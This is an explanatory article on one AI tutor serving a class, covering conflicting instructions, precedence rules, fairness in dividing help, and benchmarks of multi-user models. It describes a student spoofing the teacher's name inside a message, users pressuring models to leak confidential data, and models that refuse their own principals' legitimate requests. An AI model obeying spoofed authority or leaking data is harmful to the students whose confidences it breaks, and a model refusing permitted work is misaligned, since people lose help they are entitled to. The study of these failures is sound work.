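# One AI tutor for a whole class: dividing help, keeping confidences and judging the result

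## What a shared tutor is and what each party wants from it

A shared tutor is one AI system that teaches several students in the same class. Current ones run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The tutor uses the same instructions from the teacher in every chat, and often the same store of notes about the class. Economists use the word principal for someone on whose behalf an agent acts. A shared tutor's principals are the students, the teacher, the parents and the school. It should serve the wishes of all of them, but they do not all want the same thing.

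The simplest form gives every student a private channel, where classmates cannot see the conversation with the tutor. To each student this feels like one-to-one tutoring, and they do not see what the class shares, namely the settings the teacher chose and the notes the system keeps. In a group channel, all students in the group see every message from the tutor. An explanation for one student then takes up the others' reading time, and a hint that one student needed may spoil the problem for another. Some designs, such as the research platform CollaClassroom, combine private and group channels.

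A human tutor can also stay in charge of several students while the AI helps that tutor keep up. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tried this with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK secondary schools. The students worked through maths questions on Eedi's online platform. Some of those who got a question wrong went into a chat where LearnLM, a Google model tuned for teaching, drafted every message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it. Each student had a separate chat, and the tutor moved between them. The 17 tutors sent 74.4% of the drafts unchanged. Afterwards, 82.4% of the tutors picked "supporting multiple students at the same time" as the model's most useful feature. In *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator classes this trial as AI-led tutoring with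 human support, separate from human tutoring that an AI assists behind the scenes. The group judges that the evidence gets thinner as human contact falls.

Here, attention means the share of the tutor's turns, time or effort that goes to one student. A human tutor can attend to only a few students at once, and the Accelerator's definition of high-impact tutoring allows at most four per tutor. An AI tutor working in private channels has no such limit, and it is cheap. *StudentBench* (2026), a study of tutoring for the GRE, a US graduate admission test, puts the cost of one AI tutor at about half a cent per percentage point of improvement, compared with $4.81 for a human tutor.

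The scarcity also exists elsewhere, because a group channel carries one message at a time and a lesson has limited time. An AI tutor that waits for questions also directs its help to the students who ask them. The Accelerator describes a pair of trials in two US school districts in which 40% to 47% of the students who had to work with an AI platform on their own never used it.

### Why the software expects one person

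A language model receives its input as one long text, which the program around it assembles before every reply, so there is no separate channel for each speaker. The text has labelled parts, called roles: a "system" part for standing instructions from whoever runs the tutor, a "user" part for what the person typed, and an "assistant" part for the model's earlier replies. There is normally one user role, because developers built these formats for a conversation between one person and one machine.

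Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe what happens when more people join. The program puts each person's name before their message, joins the messages and puts them all in the single user role. A format made for groups would give each person a separate role, but none of the interfaces the team evaluated offered this. The model therefore receives names as ordinary text. A student can type the teacher's name and a colon in the middle of a message and produce text that looks much like a message from the teacher, unless the surrounding program catches it.

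Models are also trained on examples in which one user asks and one assistant answers, and then on human ratings that developers usually reduce to a single score per reply. Yang and colleagues argue that a model trained this way has no explicit representation of which user is which, what one user gives up when another gains, or who may see what. They also define the problem formally as a choice among weighted interests under fixed rules. Their tests use office roles such as a chief executive and an engineer, so they provide only indirect evidence about classrooms.

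Private channels make the difficulty less visible but don't remove it. Each channel has only one student in the user role, but the wishes of the teacher, the parents and the school still have to be included, usually in the system prompt and perhaps next to notes about other students.

### Four students at one table

In an invented example, four students share a table in a maths lesson, and one tutor talks with each of them privately and with the table as a group. Amira is ahead, Ben is behind and has a learning difficulty on file, Chloe is learning English, and Dan constantly asks for help. The teacher has told the tutor to give hints but not answers. Ben's parent wants him to get more help. The school wants records of what the tutor said, and an alert if a student seems to be in danger.

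Halfway through the lesson, Dan has asked for the answer three times. Ben has typed nothing for six minutes. Amira has finished and wants the next problem, and Chloe may be stuck on the maths or on a word. Whatever the tutor posts next in the group channel will suit some of them better than others. If it slows down and explains that Ben needs more time, it tells his three classmates something about him that they shouldn't know. If it keeps answering whoever writes, Dan gets most of the help without anyone having decided that he should.

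Like any teaching, a shared tutor can affect who learns the material, who falls further behind, whose difficulties become public, and whether an adult hears in time about a child in trouble. But because the whole class uses the same tutor, one badly chosen setting affects everyone at once.

### What the parties want, and where they collide

Recent surveys mostly cover AI at school in general, so applying them to a tutor shared by a whole table takes some inference. They still show fairly well where the competing demands on such a tutor come from.

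The most familiar conflict is over answers and hints. Students want help with their work, and more of them are getting it from AI. *Student use of AI for homework rises* (eSchool News, 2026) reported figures from the research organisation RAND showing that the share of US middle school, high school and college students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025. But the share of middle schoolers who feared that AI harms their critical thinking also rose, from 48% to 68% between February and December 2025, according to Education Week (2026). Heather Schwartz of RAND cautioned in that article that the fear does not prove the harm. K-12 Dive, also drawing on RAND, reported that most students don't consider it cheating to use AI unless they take homework answers straight from it. So Dan might well agree with his teacher's rule in a calm moment, but still want the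 answer when only ten minutes of the lesson are left.

Teachers have much the same worry. *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (Morning Consult, 2026), a survey of 1,019 US educators for IBM, found that their top concerns were students becoming dependent on AI and cheating with it. Teachers also want AI to save them time. In *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, Brenan (2026) reported Gallup figures showing that 59% of US school educators had used AI tools in the past year, and 64% of those users said it freed time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Students may not feel the benefit. MeriTalk SLG reported on a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, in which half of students said AI makes them feel less connected to their teachers.

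Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often holds it back. Adults cannot always tell which of these a chatbot is doing. Robb, a researcher who watched his teenage son solve a maths problem with ChatGPT, told Education Week (2026) that he could not judge how much support the chatbot was giving or how much his son needed.

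Hints also take longer than answers, so the teacher's rule creates a conflict over pace. The LearnLM trial gives the best evidence on this because it comes from real lessons. LearnLM asked Socratic questions, which lead a student to find the mistake instead of pointing it out. The tutors liked these questions, but when they changed a draft, the most common reason was to adjust the pace before a student lost patience (44.3% of all edits). One tutor described the model continuing to probe why an answer was right while the child, who had it, asked to leave. Amira is in the same position as that child, but Ben may need the question that annoys her, and in a group channel they both receive it.

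Students, teachers and parents also have different interests in who can see a student's private chat. A student may type things there that a classmate or parent should not read. Teachers want to know who is stuck, and the UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* (2026) promised them tools that show how pupils are progressing and where they struggle. Parents want to be told about danger, but Klein's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) reported that researchers found the chatbot too slow to tell parents about unsafe interactions. In the National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026), 86% of parents also favour barring technology companies from harvesting children's data. These wishes conflict because an alert about a private chat requires software or a person to examine the chat.

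Technology leaders in US school systems ranked cybersecurity as their top priority in CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), and most districts are paying for monitoring and detection. That mainly concerns networks and accounts, not what a child tells a tutor. But schools also monitor students' activity, and the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hand in Hand* describes the software for doing so as ubiquitous and its harms as persistent.

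The last conflict is between one child's interests and the class's. The polls are little help here because pollsters ask parents what schools should do for children in general, while Ben's parent wants something for Ben. The UK programme requires every bidder to show how its tool helps disadvantaged pupils, and ministers expect teachers to gain time for those who might otherwise fall behind. Ben's parent would approve, but Amira's might ask what her daughter gets. More private help isn't clearly better for Ben, either. The Accelerator notes that small groups with human tutors work well in secondary maths partly because students learn from each other, and that giving everyone an individual AI session is not necessarily an improvement if it takes that away.

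It would help if the school had said what it wants, but often it hasn't. Constantin (2026), in *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear*, reported from Stanford's AI Index that half of US schools have no AI policy. In the Morning Consult survey, 77% of parents wanted a say in how schools teach their children about AI, but only 20% had clear guidance on it.

### How far such tutors are in use

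Students now commonly use AI. The Star (2026), in *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, reported the Pew Research Center's figure of 54% for US teenagers. Constantin gives a higher figure, four in five students. Adak and colleagues note that Khanmigo, a tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, reaches millions. None of these figures measures how many classes share one tutor, and a student who opens a chatbot at home is not using a shared tutor.

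Official policies on AI in schools conflict. The UK government wants AI tutoring tools in schools nationally from 2027, for up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year, and *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reported in June that it had chosen the developers. In September New York City barred most student-facing AI up to eighth grade, and Los Angeles suspended generative AI for all of its roughly 378,000 students for a year (Hendrix, Mills Rodrigo and Karpas, 2026, *Across the US, School Districts Wrestle With Classroom AI Policy*). Parents' views are also mixed. In a National Parents Union poll of 1,528 parents, 77% wanted schools to teach effective use of AI, but 71% supported banning students from using chatbots throughout the school day, which on most readings would include a shared tutor (Rubin, 2026, *Survey: Most Parents Want Students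 to Use AI in School*).

Buying a tutor does not get students to use it. The Accelerator cites a study of 181,000 students with access to an extra maths platform, in which 5% used it for the recommended 30 minutes a week and 41% never logged on. Differences between teachers, schools and districts explained 57% of the variation in use.

Research has focused on one tutor working with one student. Adak and colleagues coded about 88 studies of language-model tutors for seven elements, such as whether the tutor estimates what the learner knows and whether anyone measured a result for the learner. Only 34 studies had such a result, and none of the seven elements concerns a second student. *StudentBench*, with 2,383 participants, found that AI tutoring and expert human tutoring raised GRE scores equally, but the participants were not a class. Even for one tutor and one student, the evidence is mixed.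 In the LearnLM trial, students with the supervised model solved the first problem of the next topic 66.2% of the time, against 60.7% with a human tutor alone, but the plausible range for that difference runs from slightly negative to 12 points. *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, 1 December 2026) reported a study with the opposite result.

In *EEF launches three landmark studies*, the Education Endowment Foundation announced three more trials for English secondary schools in 2027, on maths homework, science revision and biology. They should show whether a pupil learns more with an AI that guides than with one that simply answers, but they are not designed to show how one pupil is affected when another uses the same AI.

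## Deciding whose instructions the tutor follows

When the teacher forbids giving answers and Dan begs for one, the tutor can't satisfy both. Whoever sets up the tutor can settle such conflicts with a precedence rule, which states whose instructions take priority. Or the tutor can weigh interests by estimating how much each possible reply would help or hurt each person and picking the reply with the best total. The formal model from Yang and colleagues combines the two approaches.

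### Weights and hard rules

In their notation, the assistant should

> maximise Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ) over all a ∈ A, subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π)

Here a is one action the tutor could take next, such as posting a hint in the group channel or telling the teacher that Ben has stopped typing, and A is the set of all such actions. The index i runs over the principals. The example table has seven, counting the four students, the teacher, Ben's parent and the school. Uᵢ is the utility of person i, a number for how good the action is for that person. It depends on Cᵢ, the person's private context (for Ben, this includes the learning difficulty on file), and on pᵢ, the person's role and level of authority. The weight wᵢ, which is zero or more, is how much person i counts, and someone outside the model has to set it. Σ means that the tutor adds up the weighted utilities.

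The second half of the line holds the hard rules. Π is the written policy, C_share is the information the group has in common, such as the problem on the table's screen, and F is the set of actions the policy allows. Yang and colleagues include two kinds of rule. Precedence rules forbid the tutor from satisfying a request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone with more authority. Access rules let it reveal private context only to people the policy authorises. The tutor discards every action outside F before it compares any sums.

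An example with invented numbers shows how the difference affects Dan. Suppose the tutor can give him either the answer or another hint. On a scale from 0 to 10, the answer is worth 10 to Dan and 0 to the teacher, while a hint is worth 4 to Dan and 8 to the teacher. With equal weights, the hint scores higher, 12 to 10. Then Dan writes that he will give up if he gets one more hint, and the tutor lowers its estimate of a hint's worth to him from 4 to 1. Now the answer scores higher, 10 to 9. So if the tutor only weighs interests, begging works as long as it is convincing. Under a precedence rule, the answer is not in F, whatever Dan types.

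The precedence rule has its own drawback, because it applies no matter why he is begging. If the worksheet has a misprint and the problem has no solution, a strict tutor will keep giving hints that lead nowhere. Weighing handles unforeseen cases better. It seems sensible to use rules for the few things the tutor must never trade away and weights for everything else, such as which of two permitted hints to post when both Amira and Chloe will read it. Yang and colleagues tested only rule-following. Their benchmark fixes the weights, utilities and permitted actions in advance, so it measures whether a model obeys a stated policy. They leave the question of how well a model weighs people's interests to future work.

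### How well models obey a stated order

The benchmark, Muses-Bench, has three scenarios, and Yang and colleagues ran 26 models through them. All three take place in an office.

In the first scenario, several users with authority levels from 1 to 10 give instructions that may conflict. For example, a chief executive orders a project stopped, while an engineer wants the model to continue it and post updates on a blog. In 304 cases the model only lists which requests it accepts. Its selection score is twice the number of requests it correctly accepted, divided by the number it accepted plus the number it should have accepted. If three requests deserve acceptance and the model accepts them plus one other, it scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3), or about 86%. Wrongly refusing a request also lowers the score. In another 1,298 cases the model has to carry out the instructions, and a program checks what share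 of simple constraints, such as a word limit, the reply meets.

In the second scenario, the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of people who may see it. Unauthorised users sometimes falsely claim permission, apply pressure or play a role. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users to whom the model leaks nothing, and the usefulness score is the share of authorised users who get what they are entitled to. The third scenario has 216 cases in which the model has to find a meeting time that suits every required participant. In half of them, people state their availability at the start, and in the other half the model has to ask.

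| Model | Selection | Execution | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

These percentages are for four of the strongest models and the weakest one. The best models nearly always identify whose request should take priority, but they do less well on the rest of the task. For example, GPT-5.6-Sol leaks almost nothing, but it fails to give the information to about four in ten of the people who have a right to it.

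Conflict between users' instructions lowers accuracy for nearly every model. GPT-5.6-Sol met 94.2% of the constraints when the instructions agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%, but Qwen3.5-397B fell from 92.4% to 82.0% and the smaller Claude-Haiku-4.5 from 86% to 62%. The number of people may not fully explain these drops. In a control experiment with four older models, Yang and colleagues gave each model the top-ranking users' requests from the conflict cases one user at a time. Two models improved, one stayed level and Claude-Sonnet-4.5 got worse by 7.1 points.

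Writing a precedence rule into the tutor's instructions may not help. In another experiment, the team gave the same four models a verified list of each person's identity and authority, plus an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts. Qwen3-30B gained 7.3 points, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lost 5.8, and the changes for the other two could have been chance. Job titles can also interfere. When the most junior person held the highest stated authority, Claude-Sonnet-4.5 lost 6.7 points, while the other three still followed the stated levels. A school that puts a student in charge of a group task might run into this problem. Schools can't assume that a model will obey a clearly worded rule, so they should test the model they mean to use.

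Privacy got worse as conversations went on. Claude-3.5-Haiku's privacy score fell from 97% in the first round to 82% by the fifth, and Claude-Sonnet-5's fell from 99.7% to 91.1% over ten rounds. GPT-5.2's score did not fall, but it served only about 61% of authorised users. Most of the decline came in the first six rounds. A lesson can easily last more than six rounds, so a test with one question per student would not detect this decline.

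Yang and colleagues also had three people rate each of 60 cases, shown with a model's reply, on scales from 1 to 5. Half the cases were about access and half about meetings. The average ratings were 4.18 for plausibility, 4.75 for whether the task required telling users apart, 4.67 for whether the reply broke the stated policy or goal, and 3.68 for how serious the consequences were. The ratings did not cover the first scenario, which is the closest to a student arguing with a teacher's rule.

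The benchmark is also far from a classroom in other ways. It uses office roles, and a language model plays the users in the second and third scenarios. When the team used a weaker model to play them, success at scheduling meetings fell by 3 to 28 points. Yang and colleagues call the ladder of authority "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation" and warn that ranking people by seniority alone may reinforce existing inequalities of power. They argue that in real use, authority should come from an explicit policy that others can audit, and users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

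### The ranking that comes with the model

A school starts with an existing ranking, because developers train their models to follow one of their own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has five levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules rank second, and OpenAI can vary them by product or by the user's age. Instructions from the developer who builds the application rank third, followed by the user's instructions and then by guidelines, which context alone is enough to override.

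The teacher's settings would normally reach the model at the developer level and Dan's messages at the user level. The developer level ranks higher, so the teacher's "hints but not answers" setting overrides Dan's plea without a special rule. But the school has no level of its own. If its rules and the teacher's settings both arrive as developer messages, they rank equally, and the later message takes precedence where they conflict.

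OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision updates the chain of command but keeps the broad division, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within what the developers allow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions line by line, judged them "philosophically and practically similar" in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

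OpenAI prefers a ranking to the model's own idea of what is best. It wrote in March 2026 that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. A tutor should therefore not drop the teacher's method because of its own theory about Dan. Models follow the document imperfectly, though. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time, up from 72% for GPT-4o. Those figures cover the whole document, including tone and style, so they don't show how often a model correctly handles a conflict between two people.

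The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a similar order: Anthropic, then the operator that deploys the model, then the user. The order isn't strict, since users keep some protections that an operator cannot remove. The constitution also provides for several users at once. An operator can tell Claude which user has authority over which part of the work. That suits a school better than a single ranking, because a teacher's authority over the maths lesson doesn't extend to Ben's medical file.

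### Where the ranking fits badly

Ben's parent is not in the chat. If Ben pastes in an email from her asking for more help, the 2025 *Model Spec* treats it as quoted text, which has no authority unless someone higher up has delegated some to it. This default is sensible because Dan could write such an email himself in a minute, but it means that her wishes count only if the school or the teacher enters them. The 2026 revision lists care among its five values, and care includes attending to the circumstances of people whom the model's actions affect. The tutor therefore has a reason to consider an absent parent's interests, although she still cannot instruct it.

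Conflicts between two students with equal standing are harder to settle. OpenAI's 2025 text has one user level, and a later instruction at that level replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. This works well for one person who changes their mind. But in a group channel where the software puts all four students into the same user role, the tutor would follow whichever student wrote last. If Chloe asks the tutor to slow down and Dan then asks it to move on, it moves on. Dan writes the most, so he'd get his way most often. If the tutor's builder anticipates this problem, they can prevent it with a developer instruction about equal users, which outranks both students' instructions.

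Some instructions can harm a child. Suppose the teacher has told the tutor to ignore anything that isn't about maths, and Ben types that he is afraid to go home. The teacher meant the rule to exclude football and gossip, not this. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to its *Model Release Notes*, when a credible risk arises, the model should favour early intervention and encourage the young person to involve parents, guardians, or other trusted adults and professionals.

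A tutor needs more than that, because a parent may be the danger, and encouraging a child to speak to an adult does not alert one. The principles in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) describe ChatGPT's behaviour towards teenagers, so the builder of a tutor for eleven-year-olds can't rely on them. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, the model should also default to inaction when two root rules conflict. That is prudent where acting might cause the damage, but here it would mean that no adult hears about Ben.

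### Why adding up requests rewards exaggeration

If no student outranks another, adding up what they all want seems fair, but students who notice the tutor doing this may mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that acts for several people and has to learn what they want by watching them. The robot tries to do what is best for the group, while each person tries to do what is best for themselves, so each has a reason to mislead the robot.

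Averaging is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose the tutor sets one number of hints per problem for the whole group by averaging the students' requests. Amira asks for 0, Ben and Chloe for 4 each, and Dan for 6, so everyone gets 3.5. If Dan asks for 16 instead, the average becomes (0 + 4 + 4 + 16) / 4 = 6, the number he wanted. In general, his best request is the number of students times his own target, minus the sum of the others' requests. Fickinger and colleagues used the same principle to attack a standard method for inferring preferences from behaviour. In a small simulated grid, their program quickly found the false demonstration that shifted the robot towards one person's goals.

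A cleverer formula would not remove the problem. Suppose a method of group decision involves no chance, people may have any preferences at all, and everyone has a best strategy whatever the others do. By Gibbard's theorem, a result from voting theory, the method must then either allow only two possible outcomes or let one person decide. Letting the teacher decide whether anyone gets answers leaves the students nothing to gain by exaggerating, though it looks undemocratic. The two-outcome case suggests putting some questions to the table as a choice between two options.

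Even honest students can mislead a tutor that only sees their first choices. A follow-up paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, gives an example with two people and three options. The options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the other. The middle option has the highest total, 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but it is neither person's favourite, so watching what each person picks will never reveal that it is the best for the two combined.

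Their remedy for exaggeration is to make people give up some of their own benefit when they exaggerate. In what they call a collegial system, the robot learns from people's own actions, and people get enough of their benefit from those actions. Each person then maximises β times the value of their own action plus the expected value of what the robot does afterwards, where β measures how much their own action matters to them compared with the robot's. If β is large enough, honesty is always the best strategy.

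Suppose three students vote on the group's next activity. Chloe values a diagram at 0.5, a worked example at 0.4 and a harder problem at 0.1. Ben has voted for the worked example and Amira for the harder problem. If Chloe votes honestly, there is a three-way tie, which the tutor breaks at random, and she can expect 0.33. If she votes for the worked example, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she does better by lying. Now suppose each student must also work for some time with whatever they voted for, and this time matters to Chloe as much as the group's activity does (β = 1). She can then expect 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 if she votes honestly and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 if she lies, so she does better by being honest. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that, of all the preferences a voter in such a three-way vote could have, the share for which lying can help falls from a third to a ninth.

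These results are theorems and small simulations, and no students took part. Still, they support having the tutor judge what Dan needs from the work he has done on the problem, and give much less weight to how often he asks. Dan could leave his work blank to look stuck, but he would miss part of the lesson, whereas he loses nothing by asking again.

### One loyal agent for each person

A more radical solution is to stop sharing the tutor and give each student an AI agent that works only for them. The agents would settle conflicts among themselves. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests whether current models can be loyal in this sense. The agent acts for one party while talking to another whose interests may conflict. For example, it sells a car for someone, and the buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would accept. Li works for Pine AI, a company whose agents negotiate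 bills by phone.

The benchmark has 75 multi-turn test cases. An agent can fail by revealing a secret, giving in under pressure, hinting that its principal is in a hurry, writing a secret into a document, or mishandling what a third party told it in confidence. It can also fail by refusing its own principal's reasonable requests, so a model that refuses everything doesn't get a good score. The main comparison covered 36 cases, each under three sets of instructions, with 13 models and five runs.

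Nine models failed in fewer than 20% of cases, one in 46%, and three in 54% to 75%. Nearly all the failures of those last three were refusals of legitimate requests. A prompt with seven rules for staying loyal helped some of the better models, but it either didn't help the over-cautious ones or made them worse. Li and Shi also tried several kinds of further training on small models. No variant achieved both few leaks and few needless refusals, and they conclude that the trade-off is structural. That conclusion may be too strong, because it rests on a few methods and a few dozen cases, and GLM-5.3 did well on both counts in Muses-Bench, though that is a different test. The other party was always a language model, and Li and Shi expect human opponents to be harder to resist.

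Separate agents would have one clear advantage for a class, because an agent that never received Ben's file cannot leak it to Amira. But the group channel still carries one message at a time, so the four agents would have to bargain over it, and the most stubborn one might win for its student. Dan's agent would also have to decide whether loyalty means getting him the answer he wants or the practice he needs. And the prompt that Li and Shi used tells the agent to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger, which is a poor way to treat a classmate. The school would still need a precedence rule for the agents. It could keep the privacy advantage by storing each student's private notes separately while the whole table shares one tutor.

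The study's loyalty prompt made an agent refuse its own principal in 9 of 12 test cases because it mistook them for the opponent. Adding a line to each message that stated who the agent was talking to reduced this to 3 of 12, and the fix still worked when the other party faked such a line. This fix is worth copying, and Yang and colleagues likewise recommend checking identities and permissions outside the model.

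### A precedence rule for the table

The rule below is one way to apply this to Amira, Ben, Chloe and Dan. The program around the model checks who is writing and labels every message with the sender, and a name that a student types into a message doesn't change the label. If two points conflict, the tutor follows the one with the lower number.

1. **Danger.** If a message suggests that a student is at risk of serious harm, the tutor leaves the lesson aside, responds to the student in the private channel and alerts the member of staff whom the school has named for child protection. No teacher, parent or student can switch this off. The alert never goes to a person whom the message describes as the danger.
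2. **The school.** The school decides what the tutor records and who may see it, within the law, including parents' legal rights to records. Nobody further down the list can widen that access.
3. **The teacher.** The teacher decides what the table works on and how the tutor helps. At present that means hints and no answers. The teacher can enter an exception for a named student, such as worked examples for Ben, and the tutor does not mention it to the others.
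4. **Parents.** A parent's request takes effect when the school or the teacher has entered it. If a student pastes in a message from a parent, the tutor passes it to the teacher and carries on as before.
5. **Each student in the private channel.** Within points 1 to 4, students choose the pace, the language and the kind of hint. The tutor gives a fuller hint when a student shows a new attempt, and repeating the request does not count as one.
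6. **Students in the group channel.** All four have equal standing, and a later message does not cancel an earlier one from someone else. If two requests conflict, the tutor offers the table a choice between two options or moves one request to a private channel. It gives no student's private circumstances as the reason.
7. **Everything else.** If the rule doesn't cover a case, or following it seems to make no sense, the tutor tells the student so, asks the teacher, and meanwhile does whatever is easiest to undo. Students can also ask the teacher to review any decision.

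Under this rule, the tutor doesn't give Dan the answer, however often he asks, but it gives him a fuller hint as soon as he writes down a first step. If the worksheet has a misprint, the tutor brings in the teacher under point 7. Ben's parent can get him more help by asking the school, and the tutor won't tell his classmates.

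## Choosing a rule for dividing help among students

The precedence rule gives the four students equal standing but doesn't settle how much help each should get. Equal standing could mean the same number of minutes or the same amount of progress, and Ben's lesson would be very different depending on which is meant.

### What is scarce

A long explanation for Ben in his private channel takes nothing away from Amira. But the four students do have to share time in the group channel, the examples and pace of a common lesson, and any human tutor's time. A school on a tight budget may also be unable to pay for the strongest model on every question.

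*FairTutor* (Xu, 2026) addresses the budget problem by having a cheap model, Qwen3-8B, draft a reply to every question and score it from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness and whether it helps the student reason. Good drafts go straight to the student. The cheap model rewrites drafts that guide the student poorly, and the expensive GPT-5 takes over only if a draft is wrong, unsafe or still too weak after rewriting. In a test on 50 invented questions, GPT-5 answered 18%, and the system cost 28.4% as much as GPT-5 alone, assuming that GPT-5 costs 75 to 100 times as much per unit of text as the cheap model. Average quality was 4.76, compared with 4.87 for GPT-5 alone and 4.40 for the cheap model alone. GPT-5 graded the final replies, including its own, but the ranking stayed the same when Xu had DeepSeek-V4 grade them.

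Xu compares students who can pay for a premium tutor with students who can't. When classmates share one tutor, it matters what triggers the stronger model. One of Xu's comparison systems sent every hard question to GPT-5 and left the rest to the cheap model. Average quality rose to 4.54, but the share of replies within half a point of GPT-5's fell from 78% to 72%. That drop is only three questions, and the cheap model answered most of the affected ones under both systems, so it may be chance. Even so, sorting questions by difficulty could favour some students in a class. Amira asks about harder maths, so she would get the stronger model, while Ben's question about fractions would count as easy. If the tutor instead calls on the stronger model when a draft reply is poor, Ben has the same access to it as Amira.

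### Five ways to divide 30 minutes

Suppose a human tutor joins the table for 30 minutes and can talk with one student at a time. In this invented example, a student's learning gain, in points on a test, is

> gain = r × √minutes

where r is how quickly the student turns help into points. The square root means that the first minutes help most, and four times as many minutes only double the gain. Amira starts at 70 points and has r = 3. Ben starts at 40 with r = 1, Chloe at 50 with r = 2, and Dan at 60 with r = 2.

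Equal time gives each student 7.5 minutes. Greatest total gain puts each minute where it adds the most points, which here means dividing the time in proportion to r², or 9 : 1 : 4 : 4. Equal gain divides the time in proportion to 1/r², so that everyone improves by the same amount. Worst-off first gives each minute to whoever has the lowest score at that moment. A guaranteed minimum gives everyone five minutes and divides the other ten by a second rule, here greatest total gain.

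| Rule | Amira's minutes | Ben's minutes | Chloe's minutes | Dan's minutes | Ben's gain | Total gain | Final gap, Amira to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal time | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 21.9 | 35.5 |
| Greatest total gain | 15.0 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 1.3 | 23.2 | 40.3 |
| Equal gain | 2.1 | 18.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 17.3 | 30.0 |
| Worst-off first | 0 | 30.0 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 24.5 |
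| Five-minute minimum | 13.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 22.9 | 38.7 |

Equal time is easy to explain and check, and nobody has to estimate anyone's r. The total here is only 1.3 points below the maximum. But Ben gains a third of what Amira gains from the same 7.5 minutes, so the gap between them grows from 30 points to 35.5. Taking turns has worked with human tutors. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long randomised trial by Bhatt and colleagues with one tutor for every four students. Two students worked with the tutor while the other two used tutoring software, and they swapped on alternate days. Test scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), close to the 0.26 in a trial of continuous human tutoring, and the programme cost 30% less.

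Greatest total gain produces the most learning, and a school that reports average scores would look best under it, but Ben gets 1 minute and 40 seconds. The rule favours whoever gains most per minute, who need not be a strong student. If Ben and Amira swapped their values of r, he would get her 15 minutes. An earlier study by Gurung's team found that lower performers gained more from human tutors than higher performers did. If that were true at this table, the rule would send the tutor to Ben.

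It also depends on good estimates. A quiet student can easily look like a slow one. If Ben's r is really 2 and the tutor estimates it as 1, he gains 2.6 points instead of the 4.8 he would gain with a correct estimate.

Under the equal-gain rule, every student gains 4.3 points and the gaps between them stay the same. The rule gives up about six points of total gain, and one student's difficulty can lower everyone's gain. If Ben's r were 0.5, he would need 26 of the 30 minutes, and each of the four students would gain only 2.6 points.

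The argument for helping the worst-off student first is that a point may matter more to Ben than to Amira. If he doesn't understand fractions this week, he may not understand anything that builds on them, whereas she can carry on without help. But the other three students get nothing, and they would get nothing in the next two lessons either, because Ben would need 100 minutes alone with the tutor just to reach Chloe's 50 points. The rule also rewards students for looking weak, much as adding up requests rewards them for exaggerating. A milder version uses the weights from the formal model of Yang and colleagues. If each of Ben's points counts double, he gets 5.7 minutes and the total gain is 22.7.

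The five-minute minimum has nearly the same effect. Compared with greatest total gain, it raises Ben's gain from 1.3 to 2.2 points and lowers the total by only 0.4. It also protects him if the tutor has underestimated him, since with a true r of 2 he gains 4.5 points instead of 2.6. In *Brief but Impactful*, a study of human tutors in online maths practice, Borchers, Gurung and colleagues (2026) warn that a rule for directing attention can widen disparities if its signals reflect how much opportunity or visibility a student already had. They suggest tracking students no tutor has visited, and perhaps enforcing a minimum so that tutors don't pass over the quieter ones. The size of the minimum is arbitrary, though, and five minutes each for a class of 30 would take two and a half hours.

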